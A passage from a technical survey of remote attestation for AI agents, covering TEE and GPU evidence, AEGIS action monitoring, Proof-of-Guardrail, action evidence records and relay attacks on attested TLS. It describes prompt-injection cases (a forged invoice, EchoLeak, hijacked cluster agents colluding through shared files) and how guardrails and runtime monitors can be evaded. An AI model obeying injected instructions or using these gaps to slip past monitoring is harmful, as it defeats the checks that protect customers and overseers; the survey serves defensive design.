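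*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) points out that an agent with valid TEE evidence can still silently acquire tools. A measured policy is a better defence than a measured tool list, provided that something outside the agent enforces it. Omega's sample policy allows one agent to use a single tool, called market_data, and to contact a single other agent. Separate software checks every call against the policy, so an extra tool is useless unless the policy permits it. However, the policy's hash covers the tool's name but not its behaviour, so every hash would stay the same if the company behind market_data started returning false prices.

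An agent's memory is supposed to change, so there is no fixed correct value to compare it with. Omega encrypts each stored entry and includes a counter, so it can detect if the host alters an entry or restores an old copy. This would protect the bookkeeping agent's payment records from a hostile host, but it would not help if the agent itself had stored something false, for instance after reading a forged invoice.

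### Models behind another company's API

Many agents don't run their own model. They send text to a provider such as OpenAI over an API and act on the reply. The weights are on the provider's machine, where the processor running the agent cannot read them, so its attestation evidence cannot include a hash of them. Any model name in the reply is only the provider's assertion.

Jin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 in this way. Their measured code specifies which APIs the agent calls and could also check the provider's certificate, which would show that requests go to the real provider. They leave the verifier to decide whether to trust the provider.

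The cleanest solution is for the provider to run the model in a TEE and supply its own evidence, which the firm's measured code could check before sending anything. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* discusses two alternatives for when no TEE is available. In the first, replay, a checker reruns the declared model on recorded inputs and compares the outputs. Replay only approximates a real check, and if only the provider has the weights, the rerun has to go through that provider, who could use the same substitute model both times. The second is a cryptographic proof that the whole computation used the declared model, which the provider would have to cooperate in producing. Otsuka and colleagues also mention SVIP, a method intended to show that a particular model produced a particular output. Binding outputs to evidence is a separate problem from measuring the model.

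### Evidence from a processor and a GPU

If the firm runs the model itself, it will probably use a GPU, which supplies its own evidence. With Omega's hardware, AMD's keys sign the processor's evidence and NVIDIA's keys sign the GPU's. Both signatures can verify even if the processor and GPU are in different servers. A dishonest firm could run the customer's model on an unprotected GPU in one server, then send that server's processor evidence with a report from an H100 it keeps in confidential mode elsewhere.

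Omega links the two through software in the virtual machine, which checks the GPU's evidence and opens an encrypted connection to the GPU using SPDM, an industry protocol for authenticating hardware components. The GPU rejects requests that arrive outside this connection. The software then asks AMD's hardware for a report that includes three values: the user's nonce, a hash of the GPU's evidence, and a hash of a public key for talking to the user. AMD's hardware signs these values without checking them, so the user relies on the measured software to have checked the GPU and to send the model's data only over the encrypted connection.

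MITRE's framework uses a shared nonce, meaning that the GPU's nonce must be computable from the same inputs as the processor's, so the verifier can recompute it and compare. This prevents the firm from reusing an old GPU report, but a nonce alone cannot show that the two devices are in the same machine, because the firm could forward it to a GPU elsewhere. The encrypted connection rules this out, as long as the GPU's keys remain secret. Under the framework, a server with eight GPUs must produce eight GPU reports, and the whole server fails if any one of them fails.

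The two pieces of evidence may also depend on different kinds of trust. In MITRE's example deployment, the processor's certificates lead directly to the chip maker's root key, while the GPU's evidence is a token from an online service that the GPU maker runs. The customer therefore trusts the GPU maker both to build the chip and to operate the service honestly.

*An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026) proposes a common format for evidence from GPUs, network cards and other devices assigned to a confidential virtual machine. It is an individual Internet-Draft, not an IETF standard. Version 10 dates from June 2026 and expires on 25 December 2026. The evidence token has a profile identifier, a nonce and a section for each device. A section can contain the device's measurements, its certificates and a report on its interface configuration. The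 device provides this report only after locking the interface, which prevents the host from reconfiguring it.

In the draft's example, a program called the lead attester runs inside the virtual machine. It passes the verifier's nonce to the processor and to every device, collects their evidence, and signs the collection with its own key. A device's own signature on its measurements is optional. If the token includes it, the verifier can check the measurements against the device maker's certificates. Otherwise the verifier has to trust that the lead attester copied them correctly, which makes them software-measured at best. The profile also allows older devices that cannot attest. For these, the token only repeats the identification numbers the device reports, which a counterfeit card could also report.

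The general profile works with processors from Intel, AMD and Arm and with any external device that supports SPDM over the standard PCI Express connection. It does not yet support devices built into the processor chip. Its claims cover only the device's firmware and configuration, so a token can show that a GPU is genuine and correctly set up, but not which model is loaded on it.

### Changes after launch

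Suppose the firm edits the system prompt at noon and the runtime reloads it without extending a register. If the customer requests evidence that afternoon, the evidence will have a fresh nonce and signature but the hash of the morning's prompt. Some proposals do not try to detect this change. For example, the simulated check in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* runs only once, when a request first enters the system.

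*Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* (Jiang and Wang, 2025) sets out two requirements for attesting an agent that keeps a connection open for a long time while its operator updates the model, tools or policies. Before a high-impact operation, the other side must be able to get fresh evidence about both the platform and the agent's current state, tied to that connection. The mechanism should also be light enough not to require a new connection. The draft does not specify a protocol. It was an individual proposal, version 00 of November 2025, and it expired on 17 May 2026 without a newer version.

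The use case remains in an IETF working-group draft, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation with Secure Channel* (Mihalcea, 2026), which gives payments as an example of a high-impact action. Version 00 dates from July 2026, and the IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* page lists version 01, dated 15 September 2026, as the group's only working-group draft. The draft covers requirements and is not an adopted standard. According to the draft, frequent checks shorten the period in which a harmful change can go unnoticed but cannot eliminate it, and no known system can assure the relying party that every change will follow a policy it accepts.

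MITRE's framework describes in more detail how repeated checks might work. The current version, 0.9.6 of May 2026, is a draft for public review. It divides the evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the hardware and firmware, and the image layer covers the software and configuration that the firm meant to load, including weights and prompts. The runtime layer covers what happens afterwards, and the system checks it every 60 seconds by default. These checks look for changes to important kernel tables, new programs starting, and network connections to unapproved addresses. For agents that retrieve documents, the firm can list the approved databases, and the system flags connections to any others.

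The program that evaluates this evidence runs inside the TEE or next to it. It exports only a signed verdict, which keeps the customer's data private and avoids transferring gigabytes of kernel memory. The framework recommends treating a machine as failed if it hasn't reported for twice the normal interval, or two minutes by default. That is a long time for an agent with access to a bank account, so a check before each payment would suit the bookkeeping firm better. The framework also recommends supporting checks on demand.

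Even a well-timed check can miss problems. MITRE notes that an intruder with enough privilege can attach code to kernel functions without changing the tables that the basic checks cover. The runtime layer also does not inspect the content of network traffic, so it would not detect an agent leaking credentials to an approved address.

### AEGIS: attesting what an agent does

The measurements described so far identify an agent's parts. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes attesting the agent's actions instead. Its system, AEGIS, is for shared scientific computing clusters, where an agent runs with all the access rights of the researcher who started it. AEGIS is meant for cases where an attacker has hijacked an authorised agent, for example through instructions hidden in a data file. The hijacked agent still has valid credentials and may be running exactly the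 approved code.

AEGIS starts from a profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools a job may use and sets limits on data volume, running time and sharing with other agents. The user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model infer it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's ID in the cluster's scheduler. A monitoring program on each computer records when the agent opens, reads or writes files, connects to the network, sends data or starts programs. Once a second, it sends a signed record to a central verifier, which compares the record with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the job down, cuts off its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

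The verifier also raises an alert when one agent writes to a file and another reads it soon afterwards, because two hijacked agents could use the file to pass stolen data between them.

Li and colleagues tested four attacks, three times each, on a real cluster computer. The malicious instructions came from a shared file system, from another user's job on the same computer, from a compromised tool, and from a pair of cooperating agents. AEGIS detected all twelve attempts, with a median delay of about half a second because each attack began halfway through the one-second reporting interval. With a ten-second interval, the delay rose to five seconds. The verifier used about 0.04% of the processor's capacity at the one-second setting.

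On recorded versions of the same four attacks, three simpler defences (network monitoring, file auditing and a strict sandbox) each detected two, and analysing each agent separately detected none. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows.

These results are encouraging but come from a small test. The team designed both the attacks and the checks, and switching off any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through. This suggests that each check fits a known attack, and it does not show how AEGIS would do against an attacker who had studied it. The harmless workflows contained only 42 actions. If AEGIS wrongly flagged 5% of harmless actions, independently of one another, it would still have about a one-in-nine chance of flagging none of them.

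AEGIS also detects violations only after they begin. The median amount of data that escaped before detection ranged from 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. A leak that small hardly matters for a genomics data set, but 50 bytes is enough to hold a bank account number and a password.

For the bookkeeping customer, the larger difficulty is who signs the records. AEGIS does not use a TEE and assumes that the kernel, the monitoring program and the scheduler are trustworthy. This is reasonable for a computing centre that wants to watch agents on its own machines, but a remote customer who distrusts the firm would have to treat the records as asserted. The firm could make the records software-measured by putting the monitoring program in the measured image of a confidential virtual machine.

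### What a matching measurement leaves unproved

A program's hash stays the same when somebody discovers a dangerous bug in it. Omega's design explicitly assumes that a component behaves as expected once Omega has validated it, and does not try to defend against a later compromise. A code audit can help.

Even an audit of a model's weights would not settle much, because nobody can read a model's behaviour from its weights as a programmer reads source code. Testing gives some information, but a guardrail can perform poorly in tests even when there is valid proof that it ran. Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as their guardrail's safety model, and it caught only 54% of the unsafe items in a set of toxic conversations. Their system would still have produced valid evidence that the guardrail ran on the 46% it missed. A dishonest developer could make it miss more by studying the open-source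 guardrail and finding prompts that get past it. Jin and colleagues therefore warn against advertising their proof as a proof of safety.

Prompt injection is even harder to address because the attack arrives as ordinary data. Forough and colleagues explain that a conventional service's behaviour is determined by fixed code, separate from its data, while text from a document or an email can change what an agent does next. They cite EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot leak sensitive data without the user doing anything. MITRE places prompt injection outside the scope of infrastructure attestation.

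In the bookkeeping case, an invoice might contain hidden instructions to pay a new supplier. Reading the invoice would not change the agent's code, weights, system prompt or tool list, so even checking them every second would not reveal the attack. The payment program's $500 limit would still apply, and the evidence could show the customer that it was in force. Measurement is therefore most useful for the parts of an agent that restrict what the model can do, since ordinary code can enforce those restrictions whatever the model has read.

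## Tying keys, outputs and actions to an attested agent

A valid quote with the right measurement shows the customer that a correct copy of the agent was running in some TEE when the hardware signed the quote. It does not show who wrote any particular message, because anyone can copy the quote and attach it to anything. The bookkeeping firm could start the approved agent in a confidential virtual machine, collect its quote, and then answer the customer from an ordinary server running different software, and the quote would still pass every check. To prevent this, the agent can tie a signing key to the quote using the report data, the 64 bytes of evidence that the agent fills in itself.

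### A worked example with 64 bytes

1. The customer's verifier generates a random 32-byte nonce and sends it to the agent.
2. The agent's measured code generates a key pair inside the TEE. The private key stays in protected memory.
3. The code computes the SHA-256 hash of the public key, which is 32 bytes long. It puts the hash in bytes 0–31 of the report data and the nonce in bytes 32–63.
4. The hardware signs the report data together with the measurement. The agent sends the customer the quote and the full public key.
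5. The verifier checks the quote and the measurement in the usual way. It then hashes the public key it received, compares the result with bytes 0–31, and compares bytes 32–63 with the nonce it sent.
6. The agent signs each answer with the private key, and the customer checks each signature with the public key.

The report data hold a hash of the key because space is limited. In Intel's quote format, an ECDSA public key takes 64 bytes, which would leave no room for a nonce.

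Other layouts also work. *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing* (Anati, Gueron and colleagues) describes an early version of SGX in which the field had only 32 bytes, so the enclave wrote a short manifest containing its response to the challenge and its public key, and put the manifest's hash in the field. *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) uses a single hash of a public key, a nonce and an enclave's measurement. A combined hash can cover any number of items, but the verifier has to know exactly which bytes were hashed and in what order, so a profile has to specify the layout. The layout need not depend on the vendor. The Linux kernel has a common interface for requesting reports from different TEEs, and it accepts up to 64 bytes of the caller's data, although the report format still varies.

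The agent also has to sign more than the text of its answer. If it signed only "Approved", somebody could attach the same signed word to a different invoice. The signature should also cover the question and a value unique to each message. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a signed record that includes a hash of the output, a 128-bit nonce, and creation and expiry times. A verifier that keeps a list of past nonces can reject a record it has already accepted. In that design the company deploying the agent holds the signing key, so a signature shows which company issued the output. The bookkeeping customer wants to know which software produced it, which requires a key from the TEE.

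### Keys from outside, missing nonces and copied keys

Suppose the firm generates the key pair on a laptop and gives the private key to the agent in a settings file. The agent hashes the public key as before, and the quote, the nonce and every later signature verify. But the firm still has the private key, so it can sign any message. The evidence would look the same if the agent had generated the key pair itself, because the hardware signs the report data without interpreting them. Intel tells verifiers that the field may hold a public key whose private key the enclave generated, but only somebody who has read the measured code can confirm that the enclave generated it.

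In a confidential virtual machine, the customer also has to consider which programs can request a report. If the firm's administrators could log in with enough privileges, they could get a genuine hardware report containing the hash of the laptop's key. The measurement would still be correct because the launch image had not changed. The image therefore has to block such logins and stop the agent from running arbitrary commands with the same privileges.

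Without a nonce, the verifier cannot tell whether a quote is a minute or a year old. The Linux kernel's documentation recommends including a nonce, but the kernel does not enforce this, so the hardware will sign a report with zeros in bytes 32–63. An outsider who replays an old quote still cannot sign answers without the private key, but someone who has stolen that key could keep using it with the old quote indefinitely, even after the original machine was gone. With a nonce, the thief would need a running TEE to produce a new quote for the stolen key.

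If an attacker copies the private key after attestation, they can sign from any computer and the customer's checks will all still pass, because the earlier quote still matches the key. Anati and colleagues expected many services to attest an enclave only occasionally, for example at enrolment, and then rely on a key. This saves time but lets an attacker use a stolen key for longer. Requiring a new key and a new quote every hour would force the attacker to steal each new key.

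The firm can also make the key harder to steal by keeping it in a module at the highest privilege level, where Omega's monitor runs. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, such a module can hold keys that even a compromised kernel cannot read. An attacker who hijacked the agent might still get the module to sign false messages, but could not copy the key and use it elsewhere.

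The signing key identifies the program and the machine, but it may not identify a single running instance. An enclave may save a sealed copy of its signing key to disk so that the key survives a restart. Anati and colleagues explain that even when the seal key is based on MRENCLAVE, any instance of the same enclave on that machine can recover the signing key. A hostile host could therefore start two copies of the payment program with the same key and send half the requests to each. If the program enforced a daily limit by counting payments in memory, the two copies together could pay out twice the limit, all with valid signatures.

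### Releasing secrets only after attestation

The customer can also use the attested public key to encrypt the bank credentials for the agent, which starts without any secrets. The verifier has to approve the evidence before the customer sends the credentials, because the customer cannot take them back if verification fails.

*Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) extends this to several parties who want to combine their data without trusting one another. Software inside the virtual machine generates a temporary key pair, and the hardware's report ties the key's hash to the measurement and to a nonce from the data owner. The software also signs a "commitment manifest" with this key. Each owner's software checks the report, its freshness and the manifest's signature, and releases that owner's dataset only if all the checks succeed.

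A company with many agents would normally automate the decision with a key broker, a service that stores secrets and the rules about which software may have them. In *Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines*, the broker signs its replies, and the protected software checks the signature before accepting a secret. Without this check, the host could replace an encryption key from the broker with its own and later read everything the agent encrypted with the substituted key.

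Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a vendor's account of its own product, gives the example of a company that licenses an expensive model to a customer. The customer stores the encrypted weights. The broker releases the decryption key only to a TEE running an approved program with approved settings, so the customer can use the model but not copy it.

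This was hard to implement for software in containers, which package a program with its dependencies. Confidential AI attests a whole machine at launch, before its containers start, so two containers on the same machine produce the same attestation even if they run different programs. If the broker relied on the launch measurement alone, the bookkeeping firm's marketing agent could collect the bank credentials meant for its payment agent. Measured software on the machine therefore has to identify the container making each request, because the system that assigns containers to machines is outside the TEE and the host could tamper with it.

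### Proof-of-Guardrail

An agent can also tie an output to a quote without its own signing key, by requesting a quote with the output's hash in the report data. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) does this for software builds. A program inside a TEE compiles the source code and writes a document listing the source, the tools and the resulting files. The document's hash goes into the report data, so the hardware's signature on the report also serves as the document's signature. There is no separate private key for an attacker to copy, but every output needs its own quote.

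Proof-of-Guardrail, which Jin and colleagues published in March 2026, applies the same idea to an agent's responses. It addresses developers who advertise a safety filter and then skip it or quietly change it. The measured wrapper described earlier runs a local proxy, which is the agent's only route to its language model. The guardrail checks all the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs as they pass through this proxy. The wrapper then hashes the user's input together with the response and requests a signed attestation document containing the hash.

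The user can check the document offline by confirming that the signature leads back to the platform's root key, the measurement matches the published wrapper, and the hash matches the input and response the user saw. The published code creates such a hash only for responses that have been through the proxy, so a match shows that the guardrail ran first. Jin and colleagues altered a random byte of the document in 100 trials and the response in another 100, and verification failed every time.

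The system runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves, so the user has to trust Amazon's evidence. The agent is OpenClaw, an open-source program that can use many tools and talk to people on services such as Telegram. The table shows average times with and without the enclave.

| Task | In the enclave | Ordinary server | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check with Llama Guard 3 | 547 ms | 421 ms | 30% |
| Response to a safety test prompt | 2,828 ms | 2,050 ms | 38% |
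| Fact check with Loki | 20,408 ms | 15,964 ms | 28% |
| Response to a factual question | 2,408 ms | 1,930 ms | 25% |

Creating the attestation document took another 98 ms, and the user could verify it in 5 ms. Attestation was a small part of the delay, which came mostly from encryption and from routing network traffic out of the enclave. The times varied widely (the 2,828 ms figure had a standard deviation of 1,663 ms), so the exact percentages are uncertain. An extra second is probably tolerable for a chatbot.

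The cost may matter more. The enclave needed a server that costs $0.192 an hour, about 18 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary one that can run OpenClaw. Over a month, that is roughly $140 instead of $8. Jin and colleagues attribute most of the difference to memory, because a Nitro Enclave has to keep its whole runtime there.

The measured code called Llama Guard 3 through an outside company's API instead of running it in the enclave, so the proof shows only that the code requested a safety verdict. The user has to trust the API to have run the right model. The Telegram version also leaves the user's input out of the hash, so a document for the response "Yes, that is safe" would fit any other question that received the same response, unless the user also checked when the enclave had created the document.

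Jin and colleagues are most concerned about developers who deceive users while the proof remains valid. Their example is a financial news agent whose developer can get false advice past the published guardrail. The guardrail runs on every response, so every proof is genuine. Even without deliberate evasion, the Loki fact checker missed about one in five false claims in their tests. They suggest that users accept proofs only for guardrails that the community has tested and recommends, since most users will not judge a guardrail's quality themselves. This would help against weak guardrails, but a developer could still find a way past a recommended one.

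### Action evidence packages

A customer who has given an agent access to a bank account often cares more about what the agent does than what it writes. An action evidence package is a signed record of an action, the person or policy that authorised it, and the outcome. Sokolov tested a way to tie this record to the state of the machine, so that the firm could not later change the outcome without changing the evidence.

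The experiment ran on one workstation with a software imitation of a TPM. The simulated boot filled four registers, one of which represented the model. That register held only a labelled stand-in value, because Sokolov did not hash an actual model file. The action record was also synthetic. A TPM quote has a field called qualifying data, which serves the same purpose as report data in a TEE. Sokolov combined the hash of the recorded outcome with a fresh nonce and put the result in that field. A simple verifier checked the quote's signature, the qualifying data and the register values in four cases:

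| Case | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | None | Attested |
| Changed model measurement | A different stand-in value for the model | Contested: the signature is valid but the registers differ from the reference |
| Replayed quote | The quote from the good case, presented in reply to a new nonce | Expired |
| Forged outcome | A different outcome, presented with the quote from the good case | Rejected |

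The replay and the forgery both fail because the verifier computes the expected qualifying data from the outcome and the nonce, and a change to either one produces a mismatch.

Sokolov pairs each verdict about the machine with a separate verdict about whether the action was authorised. The most interesting combination is "Authorised" and "Contested", in which the agent's log shows no problem but the machine was not in the state the firm claimed. The experiment kept the authorisation verdict fixed and varied only the machine.

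All four cases came out as designed, which shows that the method can work, but they provide no evidence about real hardware. The simple verifier also did not check any chip maker's endorsements.

*Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026), a related Internet-Draft, reports a later run with Veraison, an open-source verifier. The draft is an individual proposal, not a standard, and version 06, dated 31 August 2026, expires on 4 March 2027. Veraison gave a favourable result for the good state and unfavourable results for a changed outcome and a corrupted quote. However, its reference code for TPM evidence did not compare the nonce in the quote with the one it had issued. Sokolov did not submit a replayed quote in this run, but concludes that one could have received a favourable result. A customer who sends a nonce should therefore confirm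 that the verifier checks it.

The draft's main example closely resembles the bookkeeping case. A person authorises an agent to pay one named supplier up to a fixed amount before a certain date. When the agent submits a payment, the record stores hashes of the authorisation, the payment instruction and the result, and a reference to the platform evidence. The party relying on the record checks that the supplier and amount are within the authorisation and that nobody has used the same action number before. The data that the TPM or TEE signs has to include the hash of the result. If the record only referred to the quote, the firm could write a new record that referred to the same quote.

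Hashing these details may not keep them private. Someone who can guess the supplier and the amount can hash the guess and check whether the hashes match, so Sokolov advises designers to consider adding a secret or random value before hashing.

Even with real hardware, the quote would show only that a particular outcome hash went into it. If the agent recorded a $400 payment as successful when the bank had refused it, the false record would still verify. To catch the error, the customer would have to compare the agent's record with the bank's.

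### Sampling and reproducibility

If a customer disputes an agent's decision, rerunning the same model on the same input often won't settle the dispute, because honest runs can give different answers. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose the bookkeeping agent approves payment of a particular invoice in 70% of runs and flags it for review in the other 30%. Two honest runs would disagree 42% of the time.

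The record still helps establish provenance. Sokolov explains that the quote ties a particular outcome to a particular machine state, regardless of how the software chose the tokens. The customer can therefore show that the attested agent produced the approval, although nobody can confirm this by reproducing the approval.

For an exact rerun, the firm would have to record the sampling settings and the random number generator's internal state at the start of generation. A recorded seed is enough only if the software resets the generator with a known algorithm. The rerun also needs the same numerical software and hardware behaviour, because computers round after each step of a calculation and the order of the steps affects the result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A GPU splits long sums among many processing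 units and may combine the parts in a different order each time. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the software picks, even when it always takes the most likely token, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. Sokolov's experiment used a fixed outcome and did not test any of this.

If an exact rerun isn't possible, the customer could run the model many times and estimate how often it approves the invoice. If it approved 700 times out of 1,000, the recorded approval would be unsurprising. If it never approved, the customer would have good reason to suspect that the recorded input was incomplete or that the machine ran a different model.

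## Sending evidence over a network connection, and relay attacks

The bookkeeping customer needs an encrypted connection to the attested agent before sending any credentials. Encrypted internet connections nearly always use Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web browsing. Attested TLS combines TLS with remote attestation. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that several products had combined the two badly, so that genuine evidence from one machine could lead a customer to trust a connection to another.

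### How a TLS connection agrees on keys

A TLS connection starts with an exchange of messages called the handshake. In the current version, TLS 1.3, it runs roughly as follows when the customer is the client and the agent is the server:

1. The customer's software picks a secret number x and sends a ClientHello message, which contains a random nonce and a public value, gˣ.
2. The agent picks a secret number y and replies with a ServerHello message containing gʸ. Both sides can now compute the same shared secret, gˣʸ, but an eavesdropper cannot.
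3. Both sides combine the shared secret with a hash of these two messages. This gives them handshake keys, which encrypt the rest of the handshake.
4. The agent sends its certificate, a signature over the handshake so far, and a Finished message, which is a keyed checksum of everything before it.
5. Both sides combine the shared secret with a hash of all the messages up to and including the agent's Finished message. This gives them application traffic keys, which protect the bank credentials.

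With toy numbers, g is 5 and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. If x is 3, the customer computes 5³, which is 125, and sends the remainder, 10. If y is 7, the agent sends 17. The customer then computes 17³, the agent computes 10⁷, and both get 14. Real connections use far larger numbers or elliptic curves.

After step 2, the customer has a shared secret with another party but does not yet know who that party is, because an attacker could have sent the ServerHello. The certificate and signature in step 4 are meant to identify that party.

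### Attesting before, during or after the handshake

In pre-handshake attestation, the agent obtains a quote in advance and puts it in its TLS certificate. Intel's RA-TLS, described in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018), works this way. The design needs few changes to the TLS library and adds no attestation messages to the handshake. But the quote predates the connection, so it cannot contain a nonce from the customer.

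Intra-handshake attestation, also called early attestation, produces the quote during the TLS handshake. The customer sends a nonce in the ClientHello, and the agent returns the quote with its certificate or instead of one. TLS has no field for an attestation nonce, so developers have improvised. Cocos AI, a confidential-computing system for AI, put the nonce in the field for the server's hostname.

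With post-handshake attestation, the two sides complete an ordinary handshake and then send the nonce and the quote over the encrypted connection. This usually adds a round trip.

The table summarises a comparison by Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, a talk given in April.

| Timing | What has to change | Attacks known in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-handshake | Certificate arrangements and the software above TLS | Replay and diversion |
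| Intra-handshake | TLS itself and the software above it | Diversion and relay |
| Post-handshake | Only the software above TLS | None |

### A relay with three machines

Suppose the customer's computer connects to an ordinary server that an attacker controls, while the approved agent runs in a genuine confidential virtual machine elsewhere. If the evidence contains only a nonce, a relay attack takes five steps:

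1. The customer connects to the ordinary server, believing it to be the agent, and sends a nonce.
2. The ordinary server opens its own connection to the genuine machine and passes on the nonce.
3. The genuine machine puts the nonce in its report data and returns a valid quote.
4. The ordinary server forwards the quote to the customer, whose verifier finds the signature, measurement and nonce all correct.
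5. The customer sends the bank credentials, encrypted with keys that the ordinary server holds.

A relay attack does not require the attacker to forge anything, and *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* described this danger in 2018. The usual defence is channel binding, which *A Holistic Approach for Trustworthy Distributed Systems with WebAssembly and TEEs* (2023) defines as ensuring that the party on the connection is the one that was attested.

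If the report data include a hash of the agent's public TLS key, as in the earlier 64-byte example, the ordinary server also needs the matching private key to sign the handshake.

In a diversion attack, the evidence and the connection come from the same wrong machine. The Internet-Draft *RATS Security Considerations* (April 2026) describes an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of any one machine, anywhere. The attacker redirects a connection meant for a particular provider to that machine. Tying the evidence to the connection does not prevent this, because the attacker can sign evidence for whatever connection the customer has made.

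Diversion works because the evidence shows what kind of machine is answering but not whose it is. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) found this problem in both RA-TLS and an IETF draft for intra-handshake attestation. Both designs send evidence in place of an ordinary certificate, so the customer loses the usual check on the server's identity. A better design would keep the ordinary certificate and also tie the evidence to a machine identifier from the cloud provider. The customer would then need a trustworthy list of those identifiers, and participants in the IETF discussions have asked where that list would come from.

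Two recent research designs address the problem by checking the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proves that a machine belongs to a particular organisation, which is meant to rule out machines that an attacker could physically tamper with. This would help the bookkeeping customer only if they trusted that organisation to run its machines honestly. *PRA-TLS* (2026), which attests client applications, uses a key that two protected programs can derive only if they are on the same machine. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce and the other decrypts it, so the decryption fails if an attacker relays the request to another machine.

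### Seven ways to tie evidence to a connection

In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) tested seven values that an agent could put in its report data during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that takes a description of a protocol and an attacker and checks whether any sequence of messages can break a stated goal. ProVerif treats the cryptography as unbreakable, so any attack it finds comes from the protocol's design.

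The modelled attacker can read, change and redirect all network traffic, and may also learn the agent's private TLS key. The team started from a design where it had already fixed diversion, so that the remaining attacks would be relays. The model covers connections where only the server authenticates itself and both sides exchange new public values.

The goal has the same form each time:

for all ev, k and k′: if the customer accepts evidence ev on a connection with key k, and the agent issued ev on a connection with key k′, then k = k′.

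In a relay, the customer's connection and the agent's connection have different keys, so the goal isn't met. The team checked the goal for the shared secret, the customer's handshake key and the customer's application traffic key. If it is met for the application traffic key, it is also met for the other two.

The results below are from version 21 of the draft *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026), which collects the findings. The "early exporter" is a value that TLS derives from the ClientHello.

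| Value in the report data | Shared secret | Handshake key | Application key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's TLS nonce | No | No | No |
| Customer's attestation nonce | No | No | No |
| Early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| Agent's public TLS key | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and public TLS key | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and public TLS key | Yes | No | No |
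| The team's proposed replacement | Yes | Yes | No |

A nonce alone does not stop a relay attack, because the attacker can copy it into a second connection. Including a public key in the evidence does not stop the attack either if the attacker has the private key. The early exporter gives more protection because it is derived from the ClientHello, which includes the customer's public value for the key exchange, but the exporter does not depend on the agent's reply.

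Even the team's replacement does not meet the goal for the application key, because that key depends on a hash of every handshake message up to the agent's Finished message, including the evidence. Evidence containing a value derived from the key would therefore have to depend on a hash of itself. Sardar and colleagues describe the core problem as binding evidence to a server that the customer has not yet authenticated. They conclude that intra-handshake attestation alone may be unable to meet the third goal without extra assumptions.

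How much this matters depends on how the attacker could get the private TLS key. An attacker who could read it from the agent's memory might be able to read the bank credentials too, and would then hardly need a relay. The result matters more if the key leaks once through a bug, comes from outside the TEE, or is predictable because of poor random numbers. Sardar and colleagues cite an AMD flaw, CVE-2025-62626, in which some Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. They do not claim that anyone has used it to break attested TLS. If the evidence is tied to the application key, a leaked TLS key would not be enough to get a genuine quote accepted on the wrong connection.

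### CVE-2026-33697 and the vendors' responses

CVE-2026-33697, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 and has a high severity score of 7.5 out of 10. In *TLS and TEEs*, the vendor of Cocos AI acknowledged the findings and named three other affected systems: Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp; Contrast, from Edgeless Systems; and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's design extensively without finding the flaw, though according to Sardar the review did not use formal methods.

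Sardar and colleagues give this timeline:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | The team privately reports the flaw to a vendor |
| 11 January 2026 | The team informs the IETF |
| 27 February | The maker of Cocos AI acknowledges the flaw publicly |
| 26 March | CVE-2026-33697 is public |
| 9–10 July | Privasys, another vendor, acknowledges that the flaw affects two of its products |
| 22 July | The Confidential Computing Consortium's project archives its proof of concept |
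| 23 July | The draft's authors withdraw *Using Attestation in TLS and DTLS*, an intra-handshake proposal, at version 10 |
| 29 July | Edgeless Systems publishes an advisory with a score of 7.4 |
| 4 September | Privasys archives its early-attestation code and moves to post-handshake attestation |

The timeline has no acknowledgement from Meta. Meta's first design put only the TLS nonce in the report data. Its updated specification uses an attestation nonce and the server's public key, but this combination also failed all three goals. Version 28 of the draft, from September 2026, lists Meta's system and Contrast as the early-attestation products that its authors still consider vulnerable.

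Published accounts differ in how hard they make the attack sound. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-33697*, the attacker needs physical access or an advanced side-channel or transient-execution attack to extract the key. Sardar and colleagues stress that the attack works without physical access. Both can be right, since some side-channel attacks run entirely in software. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28509* (2026) lists the detailed rating, which assumes local access and high complexity.

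The draft compares the score with that of Heartbleed, a flaw in TLS software also rated 7.5. This comparison could mislead, because anyone on the internet could exploit Heartbleed against a vulnerable server without special access.

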